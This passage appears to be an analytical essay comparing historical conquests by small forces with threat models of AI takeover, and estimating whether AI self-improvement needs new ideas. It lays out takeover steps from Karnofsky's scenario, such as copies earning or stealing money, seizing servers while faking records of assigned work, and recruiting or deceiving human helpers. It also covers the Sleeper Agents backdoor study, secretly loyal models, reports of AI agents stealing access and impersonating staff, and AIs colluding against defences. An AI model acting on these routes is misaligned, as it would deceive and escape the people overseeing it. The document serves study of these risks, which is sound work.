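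Disorder does not always lead to foreign conquest. In Japan's civil war of 1868 and 1869, both sides accepted foreign weapons and advice, but neither invited a foreign army to fight for it. The foreign powers also mainly wanted trade, which made Japan's problem easier than Mexico's had been.

Looking only at the famous conquests also leaves out the invaders who failed. Kokotajlo considered this objection and rejected it, saying that the conquistadors did not have many failures for each success. But Restall says, in the passage that Far Outliers reproduces, that failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones. His examples include the early attempts to conquer Yucatán and a journey into the Amazon. In 1534 Pedro de Alvarado, who had fought under Cortés, led an army over the Andes to seize the north of the Inca empire. He lost many of his people to the cold and found that a rival had got there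 first. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had come to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom only four reached Mexico alive.

Kokotajlo's best reply is that he knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted a third case from the same period, and found Albuquerque after about 20 minutes of searching. Three such conquerors from one corner of Europe are unlikely to be a coincidence. But because he was searching for successful conquerors, the result supports his claim that Spain and Portugal had some advantage without showing how often it was enough.

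One clear success shows that conquest does not always require an invention, even if many other expeditions failed. But estimating how likely a small force is to succeed requires counting the failures too. Even a low success rate could endanger defenders who face many attempts.

### What the successful conquests had in common

| Conquest | What was new to the world | Local allies | Disorder among the defenders | Slow recognition of the threat |
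|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aztec empire | Nothing essential | Tens of thousands of warriors | Resentful neighbours, then smallpox | The emperor let Cortés into his capital |
| Inca empire | Nothing essential | Many, after the emperor's capture | Civil war and an epidemic | The emperor came to meet Pizarro with a lightly armed escort |
| Indian Ocean ports | Cannon-armed ocean-going ships | Soldiers, merchants and rival rulers | Rivalry between ports | Less clear |
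| China | Little; mainly better organisation | Defectors, and at first the Song | Wars between dynasties | The Song helped to destroy the Jin |
| Bengal | Nothing essential | A general and a group of bankers | A plot at court | The ruler left Mir Jafar in command |
| France | A new way to combine known weapons | None that mattered | Political division | Commanders misjudged where the main attack would come |

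The conquests of Mexico, Peru and Bengal are strong evidence that a conqueror does not need something nobody has had before, and the Mongol conquests are nearly as strong. The conquests in the Indian Ocean and France are weaker evidence, because armed ships and massed tank divisions were both fairly recent at the time.

The table suggests that small forces need local help. Everyone in it who began with a few hundred or a few thousand soldiers found local people who would fight, pay or stand aside for them. Pizarro captured the emperor without allies, but he needed them to hold the country. Germany conquered France without important local allies, but it was a great power with an army of millions.

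The defenders' slowness was understandable. Moctezuma, the Tlaxcaltecs and the Song all treated the newcomers as a familiar kind of rival, one who might accept gifts, share power or go home. By the time they understood the difference, the invaders had taken a hostage, gathered an army of allies or come to share a border with them. Japan's leaders avoided this mistake largely because they had seen China make it.

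## Whether AI could take power without new technology

Cortés and Clive took over countries without inventing anything. Unlike them, an AI system has no body. It also starts with no money or legal standing, and it runs on machines that other people can switch off. People who think AI could seize power anyway disagree about whether it would have to invent something first.

### Winning with technology that nobody foresees

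Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect superhuman AI to invent a great deal. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue in their book that people who build such an AI will by default lose control of it, and that humanity may not survive. *Resources for Chapter 6*, the online companion to the book's chapter on the conflict, "We'd Lose", discusses technologies that the AI might realistically develop.

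Yudkowsky and Soares compare a conflict between humans and AI to a chess game against a far better player, who you can predict will win even though you can't predict the moves. Nobody in 1800 could have described a nuclear weapon, and we may be equally unable to describe whatever defeats us.

The chess analogy gives limited support to the claim that AI could take power without new technology. A champion wins with the same pieces as the opponent, which shows what skill alone can do. But an AI would start with hardly any resources, like a champion missing most of the pieces, and a champion can lose with that handicap.

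In the book's story, an AI called Sable begins plotting while its makers have it working on hard mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis. Sable steals a copy of itself, gets money, recruits people and has them release an engineered virus that causes cancer. The survivors then give AI more computers and robots because they need treatments and have lost so many workers. Technology that people could not have foreseen wipes out humanity only later. So even in this story, most of the rise to power relies on theft, hired help and a new disease. A Lawfare review treats it as an open question whether an AI with its own goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

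### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI would not need to be smarter than people to defeat humanity. In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he imagines AI that can do whatever a person working remotely can do, and assumes that copies of it cooperate to overthrow humanity. He asks whether they could succeed and leaves why they would try for later. He thinks we would worry if a huge, growing population of skilled people on another planet were attacking us over the internet, and that we should worry about AI for the same reason.

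His estimate of their number relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. Computing is measured in FLOP, single steps of arithmetic. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that one copy uses 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. The computers that trained the model could therefore run it for

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years.

That is enough for 317 million copies to run for a year each. The division is correct, and so is his comparison with the world's working-age population, of which 317 million is about 6 per cent. He could have claimed more. If training took four months, the same computers could run about 950 million copies at once. Copies also don't sleep, so 317 million would work as many hours as 1.4 billion full-time workers. But he assumes each copy needs only a tenth of the computing power in his source's central estimate, which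 would leave only 32 million copies.

That source is *Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when AI would reach human level. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the forecast's main error was its estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra expected better algorithms to make each unit of computing about 30 per cent more effective every year, but the actual gain was about 200 per cent, a tripling.

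Correcting the error means that human-level AI should arrive sooner than Karnofsky assumes and take less hardware to train. Over five years, the faster rate cuts the computing needed for training by an extra factor of about 65. If running a copy took as much computing as before, the training hardware would then support about 5 million copies instead of 317 million. But better algorithms usually reduce the computing needed to run models as well, which could make up much of the difference.

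### What the models of 2026 change

The largest known training run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. By Karnofsky's figure for the compute each copy needs, that would be enough to run only 158,000 copies for a year.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, uses a different method and gets a much larger number. It estimates that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. A person thinks at a rate of about 240,000 tokens per eight-hour day, so this output would equal the work of 80 million people. But GPT-5 needed 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do what a programmer does in a day, which reduces the figure to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Epoch AI's final estimate was 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million, and it counted only tasks that AI could already do.

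The supply of AI chips has grown since then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the five leading developers together used the equivalent of 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. The earlier estimate assumed 480,000 for running OpenAI's models. If all five developers had used every chip to run digital workers, with the same efficiency, they could have run about 90 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* adds that these companies probably used less than half of the world's AI computing.

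| Basis | Copies or equivalent workers |
|---|---|
| Karnofsky's assumptions | 317 million |
| The same, with his source's central running cost | 32 million |
| Karnofsky's running cost, largest known training run | 158,000 |
| OpenAI's models in October 2025 | 7 million |
| All chips of five developers at the end of 2025 | About 90 million |

The numbers in the table differ by a factor of 2,000, which shows how little anyone knows about how computing power converts into human work. The amount of work also depends on how fast the copies run. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed, using 6 per cent of its computing power. Those copies would do as much thinking as 50 million at human speed, with fewer of them to coordinate.

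Models that reason at length before they answer weaken Karnofsky's assumption that AI is cheap to run. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) points out that if a model needs 100 times as much computing per task to reach its level of ability, the same chips can handle only 1 per cent as many tasks at once. The first human-level AI might cost more than the people it could replace, which would give researchers and governments time to study it before it spread.

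*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* concludes that Karnofsky's scenario is much less plausible if the first human-level AI is as expensive to run as OpenAI's o3, which cost about $3,000 per visual puzzle at its highest setting. Readers replied that developers can train the next model on the answers an expensive one has found, so that it needs less searching. Epoch AI's price data supports this reply. The cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, and at those rates a model that is a thousand times too expensive would become affordable in about one to three years.

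An AI takeover may be limited more by what each copy can do than by how many copies there are. Karnofsky assumes that each copy can do a remote worker's whole job. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a test of six models on tasks from Epoch's own staff. None of them, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch's standard for employees. Ninety million copies that can do only parts of a job are less dangerous than ninety million that can do all of it, though a takeover may not need the parts they can't do.

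### From money to survival

The AI copies in Karnofsky's scenario would need a place to operate where nobody could shut them down. He calls this an "AI headquarters" and suggests several ways they could get one. The table breaks the scenario into steps, with a judgement about what each would require.

| Step | Existing ways to do it | What would have to be new to the world |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Paid work, trading, fraud, theft | Nothing |
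| Access to computers | Rented servers, stolen passwords, software flaws | At most, new flaws of known kinds |
| Human helpers | Wages, blackmail, deception, honest bargains | Nothing |
| Control of force | Winning over commanders, hijacking drones | Nothing, if armed forces already depend on AI |
| Survival without people | None so far | Machines that can run and repair an industrial economy |

Getting money is the most plausible step. North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. An AI would also be able to earn money honestly, though a million identical AI traders would soon compete away each other's profits.

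Anyone can rent a server remotely. Karnofsky also thinks that AI systems could take over the machines they already run on, while faking records of doing their assigned work. He expects keeping human-level AI scarce to provide little safety, because a single escaped copy would then find plenty of computing power and little competition for it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence that AI agents could steal access, although those agents didn't then set up a base of their own.

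AI systems might recruit helpers by offering them good positions after the takeover, much as Clive offered Mir Jafar a throne. They could also lie about who they are. In October 2026, AI agents in another organisation's safety test probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, but they reached no private data. Keeping thousands of allies loyal through a war is much harder than tricking one employee, and nobody has tested whether AI can do this.

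Whether an AI could gain control of military force depends heavily on what governments do beforehand. An AI that already operates a country's drones could use them against that country. One that starts with only rented servers would have to win over soldiers or build weapons, and large weapons factories are hard to hide.

### Coups by people who already have power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a shorter route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). The plotters they consider are people who already have power, such as a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company.

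People plotting to seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and those others can refuse. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, parliament voted it down within hours. The country's Constitutional Court later credited this partly to soldiers and police who had been slow to carry out their orders. A leader whose soldiers and officials were machines would not need this human cooperation.

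Davidson and his co-authors worry about AI that obeys one leader instead of the law. They also worry that a developer could secretly train models to be loyal to a particular person, and that a small group could have sole access to the best AI for planning, hacking and designing weapons. Of these, only designing weapons would clearly require new technology.

A crude form of secret loyalty already exists. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. It would be much harder for a model to serve one person in secret for years, in situations the developer never foresaw.

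Plotters today mainly lack an army that runs on AI. They would get one through government purchases, which don't depend on whether AI can make discoveries. This route also doesn't require the AI to rebel. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky said he would still work full-time on AI if he knew it would do exactly what people wanted, partly because the person in charge might have terrible values.

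### Losing influence without a plot

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control without anyone seizing it. In their view, economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of the work, companies and governments would have less reason to care what people want.

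Each loss could make the next one easier. Companies that earn their money from AI would lobby for laws that favour it, and AI would write more of the news and entertainment that shape what voters want. Kulveit and colleagues think this could leave people permanently powerless, or even extinct, without any sudden jump in AI's abilities.

Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because many of their governments need little tax revenue and rarely listen to their citizens. But Norway has remained a democracy, and it had strong institutions before it found oil. This suggests that the institutions a society has when AI arrives could matter a great deal. Citizens would also start with votes and property, and could use both to slow the process.

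This account requires AI to be able to replace most workers, but not to invent anything. If models remain bad at unfamiliar work, the people who can do that work will keep some bargaining power. But they may be a small minority, and their interests may differ from everyone else's.

### Byrnes on running the world alone

The best argument that known methods are not enough comes from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. He told the podcast host Liron Shapira in February 2026 that language models perform worse as a task moves further from anything people have done or written about. He accepts that their training data cover an enormous amount, including most everyday programming. But he guessed that if he spent a year privately inventing a strange programming language, a model would be worse at using it than he was.

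Byrnes also imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new data. People invented language, science and a world economy over that kind of period with no outside help, but he doubts that the models would build up knowledge in the same way. He thinks a model might come up with an important new concept but could not then spend months building on it. The concept would exist only in the text the model was working with, and not in its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training.

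Byrnes thinks language models could not wipe out humanity and run the world by themselves, but he does not rule out that they could do terrible harm, and he encourages people to work on preventing it. When Shapira suggested that a takeover might not need the missing ability, Byrnes leaned towards disagreeing but ended by saying he did not know. He estimates a 90 per cent chance of doom, mostly from a different kind of AI that he expects later.

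The mathematical results of late 2026 are some evidence against his view, because the Riemann proof required a much longer chain of new reasoning than he might have expected from a language model. A computer could check each step of that proof, but nobody can check a plan for running the world's industry that way.

Making advanced chips without human workers would be hard for an AI, because it would have to replace the technicians, the suppliers and the suppliers' suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, using parts from thousands of suppliers. When the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC built a factory in Arizona, a shortage of skilled workers delayed production, and the company brought in technicians from Taiwan.

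An AI that took power might not need new chips immediately. While Meta was training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, faulty chips interrupted training 148 times in 54 days. If every interruption meant that a chip had failed permanently, about 6 per cent would fail in a year, and at that rate half would still work after 11 years. Electricity would run out much sooner, because gas plants need a constant supply of fuel, nuclear reactors need refuelling about every two years, and people have to repair power lines brought down by storms.

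No robot workforce can yet do all of this. Most of it may require only familiar engineering, but every industrial economy so far has run on human labour, so the AI would have no working example to copy. It would have to solve thousands of unfamiliar problems in the right order before it lost electricity. If Byrnes is right about what language models do poorly, they would fail at this.

The AI doesn't need to invent the robots, though. Companies are already trying to build general-purpose robots, and an AI that could wait might take those over. Until then it could keep people working. Byrnes himself raised this possibility when he said that language models might hold humans as slaves.

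### Rival AIs, states and institutions

Karnofsky says little about governments in his scenario. He answers the objection that rival companies and countries would keep each other's AI in check by arguing that ownership won't matter if the AIs cooperate against people. That is true, but the dispute is about whether they would cooperate.

In the discussion of *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a reader suggests that AIs from different companies might collude. Even hundreds of companies would train their models with similar methods and data, so the models could end up with similar goals. If people relied on AI to build their defences, it could fail to build the ones that mattered. The agents at Hugging Face did share what they found, but one company had launched them all. An AI with slightly different goals from the others might do better by reporting the plot and asking for a reward.

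Rival states might also stop a takeover before it began. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz discusses a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which countries deter each other from building superintelligence, on the model of nuclear deterrence. This would work only if they detected such a project in time. But rivalry could also make a takeover easier. A government that feared falling behind might give weapons to its AI, along with a guarded site that has its own power supply. The AI copies in Karnofsky's scenario would otherwise have to get such a headquarters by trickery.

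Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. Power depends on access, tools and institutions. A brilliant adviser with no money, keys or authority can do very little, so organisations can limit the danger by restricting what AI systems can access and by testing them on minor jobs first. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences, partly because the law often requires caution.

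AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies with the example of a major website that released an untested update of its chatbot in 2025. The chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" and produced violent abuse for hours. The site took it down briefly, and millions of people then went back to trusting it as an authority. This shows carelessness, but answering questions on a website is a much less sensitive job than running a power grid.

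The agents at Hugging Face are a better counterexample, because they took access that nobody had given them. Large numbers of copies could do this more often. But the company soon regained control, and stolen passwords don't give anyone the authority to command an army. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore fairly strong when applied to AI systems that start with nothing, but much weaker when applied to a coup by a president, who already has the access and the institutions.

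### Control, killing and survival

A group can seize control without killing many people, though people often use "takeover" to mean that AI kills everyone. In Wiblin and Harris, Karnofsky says he does not understand why some researchers are sure that a takeover would mean extinction. Leaving people a comfortable life on Earth might take very little of a powerful AI's resources.

Mass killing needs no invention either, since the United States and Russia have thousands of nuclear weapons. A 2022 study led by Lili Xia estimated that a full-scale nuclear war between them could starve more than five billion people. An AI would still have to gain control of those weapons or trick someone into using them, and both countries have guarded against that for decades. The war would also destroy the power stations and factories that kept the AI running. An AI that did not care whether it survived could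 accept that, and so could a person who used AI to carry out mass killing.

An AI that aimed to keep running would have a reason to keep people alive until machines could replace them. The takeover that requires the least invention would therefore leave the AI dependent on millions of workers, who could strike, sabotage its equipment or cut its power.

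## Whether AI self-improvement needs new ideas

AI systems that cannot run an industrial economy today might manage it after a few more rounds of AI research, and AI already does some of that research. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea of self-improving AI to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument assumes a machine that already surpasses people at all intellectual work. The systems of 2026 do some parts of AI research well and others badly, so it matters which parts need new ideas.

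### The tasks that make up AI research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a scheme from Epoch AI to divide AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing the results and communicating them. Four kinds of task matter most to the question of discovery.

| Task | Example | What would have to be new to the world |
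|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Making a model answer users faster | Nothing |
| Running and watching experiments | Noticing that a training run has gone wrong | Nothing |
| Choosing experiments | Deciding which way of filtering text to test next | Usually only the result |
| Finding new architectures or training methods | Changing how a model connects the words in a text | A new combination, and sometimes a new concept |

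Almost every experiment produces a new measurement, such as how much a certain filter improves a model, but this is a very modest kind of discovery. Only new architectures (the layout of a model's calculations) and new training methods might require the kind of idea that Patel and Wolf were looking for. OpenAI points out that a failure at any step can hold up the whole process, so fast coding would not help much if progress depended on rare ideas.

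### Where past gains came from

Researchers often measure improvements in methods by how much less computing a model needs to reach the same performance. A method that halves the computing counts as a twofold gain, and successive gains multiply. A 2024 study led by Anson Ho estimated that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify which changes were responsible.

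They took a small model of modern design, undid its improvements one at a time and measured how much more computing it then needed. Undoing most of the improvements less than doubled the computing needed. The individual gains multiplied together should have made the modern design 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, the leading design before 2017, but it was only 7.9 times as efficient because some of the improvements overlapped. The total gain rose to about 76 times when they included other studies' estimates for changes they had not tested, including better data.

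Most of the missing gain depended on scale. An LSTM reads a text piece by piece and carries a running summary forward. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, lets each piece draw directly on all the earlier ones. Its advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the amounts of computing that developers used in 2023:

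| Change | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7-fold |
| Smaller changes combined | 2.6-fold |
| All of these | About 3,360-fold |

Because the gains multiply, it is fairest to divide the credit using logarithms. By that measure, the transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the total gain, and the transformer and the better balance together account for 88 per cent. These figures rest on a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), while GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion. The two changes still account for most of the gain if the difference between the trends is a quarter larger or smaller than measured.

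Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may also depend on fundamentally new architectures. But the transformer largely recombined existing ideas. Translation programs had used its central mechanism, attention, since 2014, and its designers took other parts from image recognition. Their bold step was to drop the running summary of the text that earlier models kept, which most people in the field had thought necessary.

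Finding a better balance between model size and training text took even less imagination. In 2022 DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they used. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, suggests that nobody had noticed earlier because the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge, and because finding it took many expensive runs. An AI with a large computing budget but no original ideas could have made this correction.

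Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on data, which may matter as much as model design. Patel, who posed the question about missing discoveries in 2023, later studied this with Han. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), they trained small models on combinations of public data and model designs from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The comparison begins after the switch to the transformer, so it leaves out any gain from that change. The 2019 data came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, developers were training a separate program to predict which pages would improve a model.

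Ryan Greenblatt told Patel and Han that automated researchers could find many improvements simply by training models on different data and comparing the results. That process has a limit, because most of the datasets Patel and Han tested were selected from the same copy of the web. Large models may also gain less from careful data selection than small ones. Patel and Han think better model designs helped mainly by making much larger training runs possible, which their measure of efficiency does not capture.

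Byrnes thinks that better learning algorithms have added perhaps a factor of ten since the transformer. He checks this against the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2, which fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73, roughly 600-fold. He guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better data 8, better learning algorithms 5 and engineering improvements 2.5, though many other combinations would give the same total.

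In 2025 Amodei guessed a much higher figure, about a fourfold gain every year. Byrnes, who says he has never trained a language model, suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips and its use of chip capacity falls from 60 per cent to 40. If its engineers bring the figure back to 60, they may record a 1.5-fold improvement in methods, although the gain came from the extra chips.

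Both histories also leave out much of what has happened since 2023. Developers now use a form of reinforcement learning that gives models problems with checkable answers and rewards correct ones. One reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* objected that this is also an efficiency gain, since a small model trained this way can match a larger one that wasn't. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) includes such methods in its estimate that the computing needed to match an earlier model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. Reinforcement learning is decades old, so this large gain also came from putting a known method to a new use.

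AI has produced some efficiency gains by itself. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a program, a computer scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. One program it produced, which assigns jobs to computers, recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. Another sped up an operation used in training the Gemini models by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. Doubling efficiency would take about 70 gains of 1 per cent, so gains of this size would not start an intelligence explosion unless they came very quickly.

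### The condition for accelerating growth

Whether improvement speeds up depends on how quickly further gains become harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use a standard equation from economics for technology in general. Applied to AI software, and leaving out a constant, it becomes

growth rate of A = L^λ × A^(−β)

where A is the quality of the software and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder each further percentage gain becomes as the software improves.

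If AI does the research, better software means more or better researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β. If β is greater, the software keeps improving but each doubling takes longer than the last.

The table shows one case on each side of the line. Both use MacAskill and Moorhouse's value of 0.75 for λ and assume that the first doubling takes 12 months.

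| | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in growth rate with each doubling | Up 19 per cent | Down 16 per cent |
| Second doubling | 10.1 months | 14.3 months |
| Third doubling | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| Time for 17 doublings | About 6 years | About 95 years |

Seventeen doublings make a factor of about 130,000. MacAskill and Moorhouse very roughly estimate that language models need about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as people do, so there may be room for that much improvement.

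They put β at 2.4 for technology as a whole, far above λ. If AI software followed that pattern, each doubling would take about three times as long as the one before. But software seems easier to improve than most things. They cite estimates from several fields in which doubling research effort more than doubled the software's performance, which corresponds to λ > β. They think automated AI research is about as likely to accelerate as not.

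A speed-up in research does not by itself mean the condition holds. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper office copier. It saved researchers trips to the library, including the Xerox researchers who were designing better copiers. Photocopiers therefore helped improve photocopiers, but the effect died out almost immediately.

The equation also leaves out the computers that researchers need for experiments. If labour and computing contribute equally to research and the supply of computers stays fixed, the effective value of λ halves, from 0.75 to 0.375. With β at 0.5, growth then slows down instead of accelerating. Automated researchers could still partly make up for the fixed supply of computers by choosing better experiments.

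Running out of ideas to recombine would raise β. Suppose that one experiment in 50 improves a model by 1 per cent. If the software's quality doubles and the success rate falls to one in 71, β is 0.5; if it falls to one in 100, β is 1. Researchers tend to try the most promising combinations first, and the gap between 21.7 and 7.9 in Gundlach and colleagues' experiment shows that tricks which help separately may add less together. In Weitzman's model, however, every success creates new pairs to try, which would tend to lower β.

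A new architecture can bring β down again, because researchers can test old techniques on it and find new ones that suit it. AI limited to known ideas could therefore accelerate its own progress for a while, then stall without a new architecture like the transformer. We don't know how long the acceleration could last, and the AI might become dangerous before it stalled.

Finding the next transformer might take a lot of computing as well as a good idea. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method whose advantage grows with scale may look unimpressive in small tests. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that this pattern could count for or against an intelligence explosion, depending on one's other assumptions. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that a different limit, the need for huge numbers of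 examples of every job, would slow an explosion but not stop it.

### What the companies measured in 2026

OpenAI estimated in November 2026 that in October its agents had completed, without help, 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The mix of tasks also changed over the period, so part of the increase may be due to researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

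*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Neither kind of work requires a discovery, so much of what still held the agents back was difficult but ordinary engineering.

People still supplied most of the ideas. In August, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote. Researchers the company interviewed complained about the agents' judgement, and said that the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development had come from people. But they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, for the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would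 keep their lead in ideas.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures from OpenAI and Google to argue against forecasts of imminent superintelligence. He looks at the length of task that an agent completes 80 per cent of the time. An extrapolation from benchmarks gave 26.7 hours for the best models of September, which he calculates is 133 times OpenAI's own figure for real research (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes). Real tasks are messier than benchmarks, but Naam also lists the objection that some of the tasks researchers assign may be impossible for anyone.

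Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction, with a person supervising. The company weighted tasks by how long they would take people and relied partly on Claude's own ratings. OpenAI's 46 per cent is not comparable because it is a success rate on tasks that people had already chosen to hand over.

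METR tried to measure how much AI assistance speeds up AI progress. It found that Anthropic's models had improved on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Salvaggio reports METR's estimate, made "with substantial uncertainty", that AI assistance caused 80 per cent of the acceleration, or about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase over the historical rate. Outsiders cannot check this estimate because Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful. A single measurement also cannot show whether each improvement speeds up the next, as the growth condition requires.

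AI can also do much of a company's research without speeding up its progress. If gains become harder to find, the company needs more and more research labour to keep progressing at the same rate, and AI could supply the extra labour. Lambert (2026) similarly argues in *Lossy self-improvement* that self-improvement is real but will not lead to a sudden takeoff.

### Byrnes's undiscovered learning method

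Steven Byrnes thinks all this concerns the wrong kind of AI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he predicts that language models will never reach superintelligence and that somebody will eventually discover a different way for machines to learn. He expects it to resemble the way the human brain learns.

He cites the brain as evidence that such a method exists. People hunted and gathered with the same basic brain design that they later used to invent farming, science and computers, and nobody had to redesign it for each task. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex, the brain's outer layer, does this, and no simulation based on these theories comes close to matching the cortex.

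Byrnes believes that once the new method does anything impressive, between zero and 30 person-years of further work might be enough for superintelligence. The forecast *AI 2027* estimates millions of person-years for the same gap. Byrnes argues that language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which brings them quickly to what people know but makes it hard to go further. A system that learned everything for itself would have no such shortcut, so nearly all the work would be in making it useful at all. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games from scratch. It took little extra work to get AlphaZero far beyond the level of a good human player once it had reached that level, which was the hard part.

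Byrnes also guesses that the graphics chip in one gaming computer could train such a system to human level, perhaps in a couple of weeks. If so, the growth condition would hardly matter. AI might well improve itself, but he thinks that by the time it was good at AI research, it would already be good at everything else.

The brain is stronger evidence that a better learning method exists than that such a method is simple. Byrnes argues that the design has to fit in the human genome, but the genome holds about 750 megabytes, enough for a very complex design. He makes clear that his figure of zero to 30 person-years is a guess.

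Byrnes sees some support for this view in the history of language models, where one large change, the transformer, came first and later improvements to the learning algorithm added little. The large gains from reinforcement learning count against this reading, because they came years after the transformer and took a great deal of work. Byrnes replies that language models went through a long series of improvements because they depend on data and computing, and he does not expect the new method to share that dependence.

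### The Riemann hypothesis as an example

One objection to Byrnes is that companies have spent billions of dollars on AI, so somebody should have found this method by now. He answered with the example of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved even though a proof would earn a million dollars and guarantee lasting fame. "I guess it's hard," he wrote, adding that the proof might turn out to be simple once somebody found it.

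The proof of November 2026 supports his answer to the objection. Mathematicians failed for 167 years to prove something that was true and provable, so decades of failure to find a better learning method do not show that none exists. But the proof is not evidence that one exists, and it does not support his hope of simplicity, because even the shortened version is very long. Mathematicians may still find a simpler argument.

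The proof counts more heavily against another of Byrnes's claims, that language models would help in the search for the new method only as ordinary research tools do, like a programming library or a search engine. Claude did much more than that for the Riemann hypothesis, since no search engine could have supplied the technical theory. If a language model can do this in mathematics, it might also find a large part of a new learning method, and the discovery could come sooner than Byrnes expected.

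A computer can check a mathematical proof step by step. Nobody can check a learning method that way, so a researcher would have to build each candidate, train it and see what it could do.

Byrnes's own estimate of the computing needed makes that kind of search look feasible. If one chip can test a design in two weeks, 100,000 chips could test 2.6 million designs a year, and the five leading developers were using more than 50 times that many chips at the end of 2025. Automated search works best when each test needs little computing, as AlphaEvolve and the software flaws Claude found show. So if Byrnes is right that the method needs little computing, he has less reason to think that language models will not find it.

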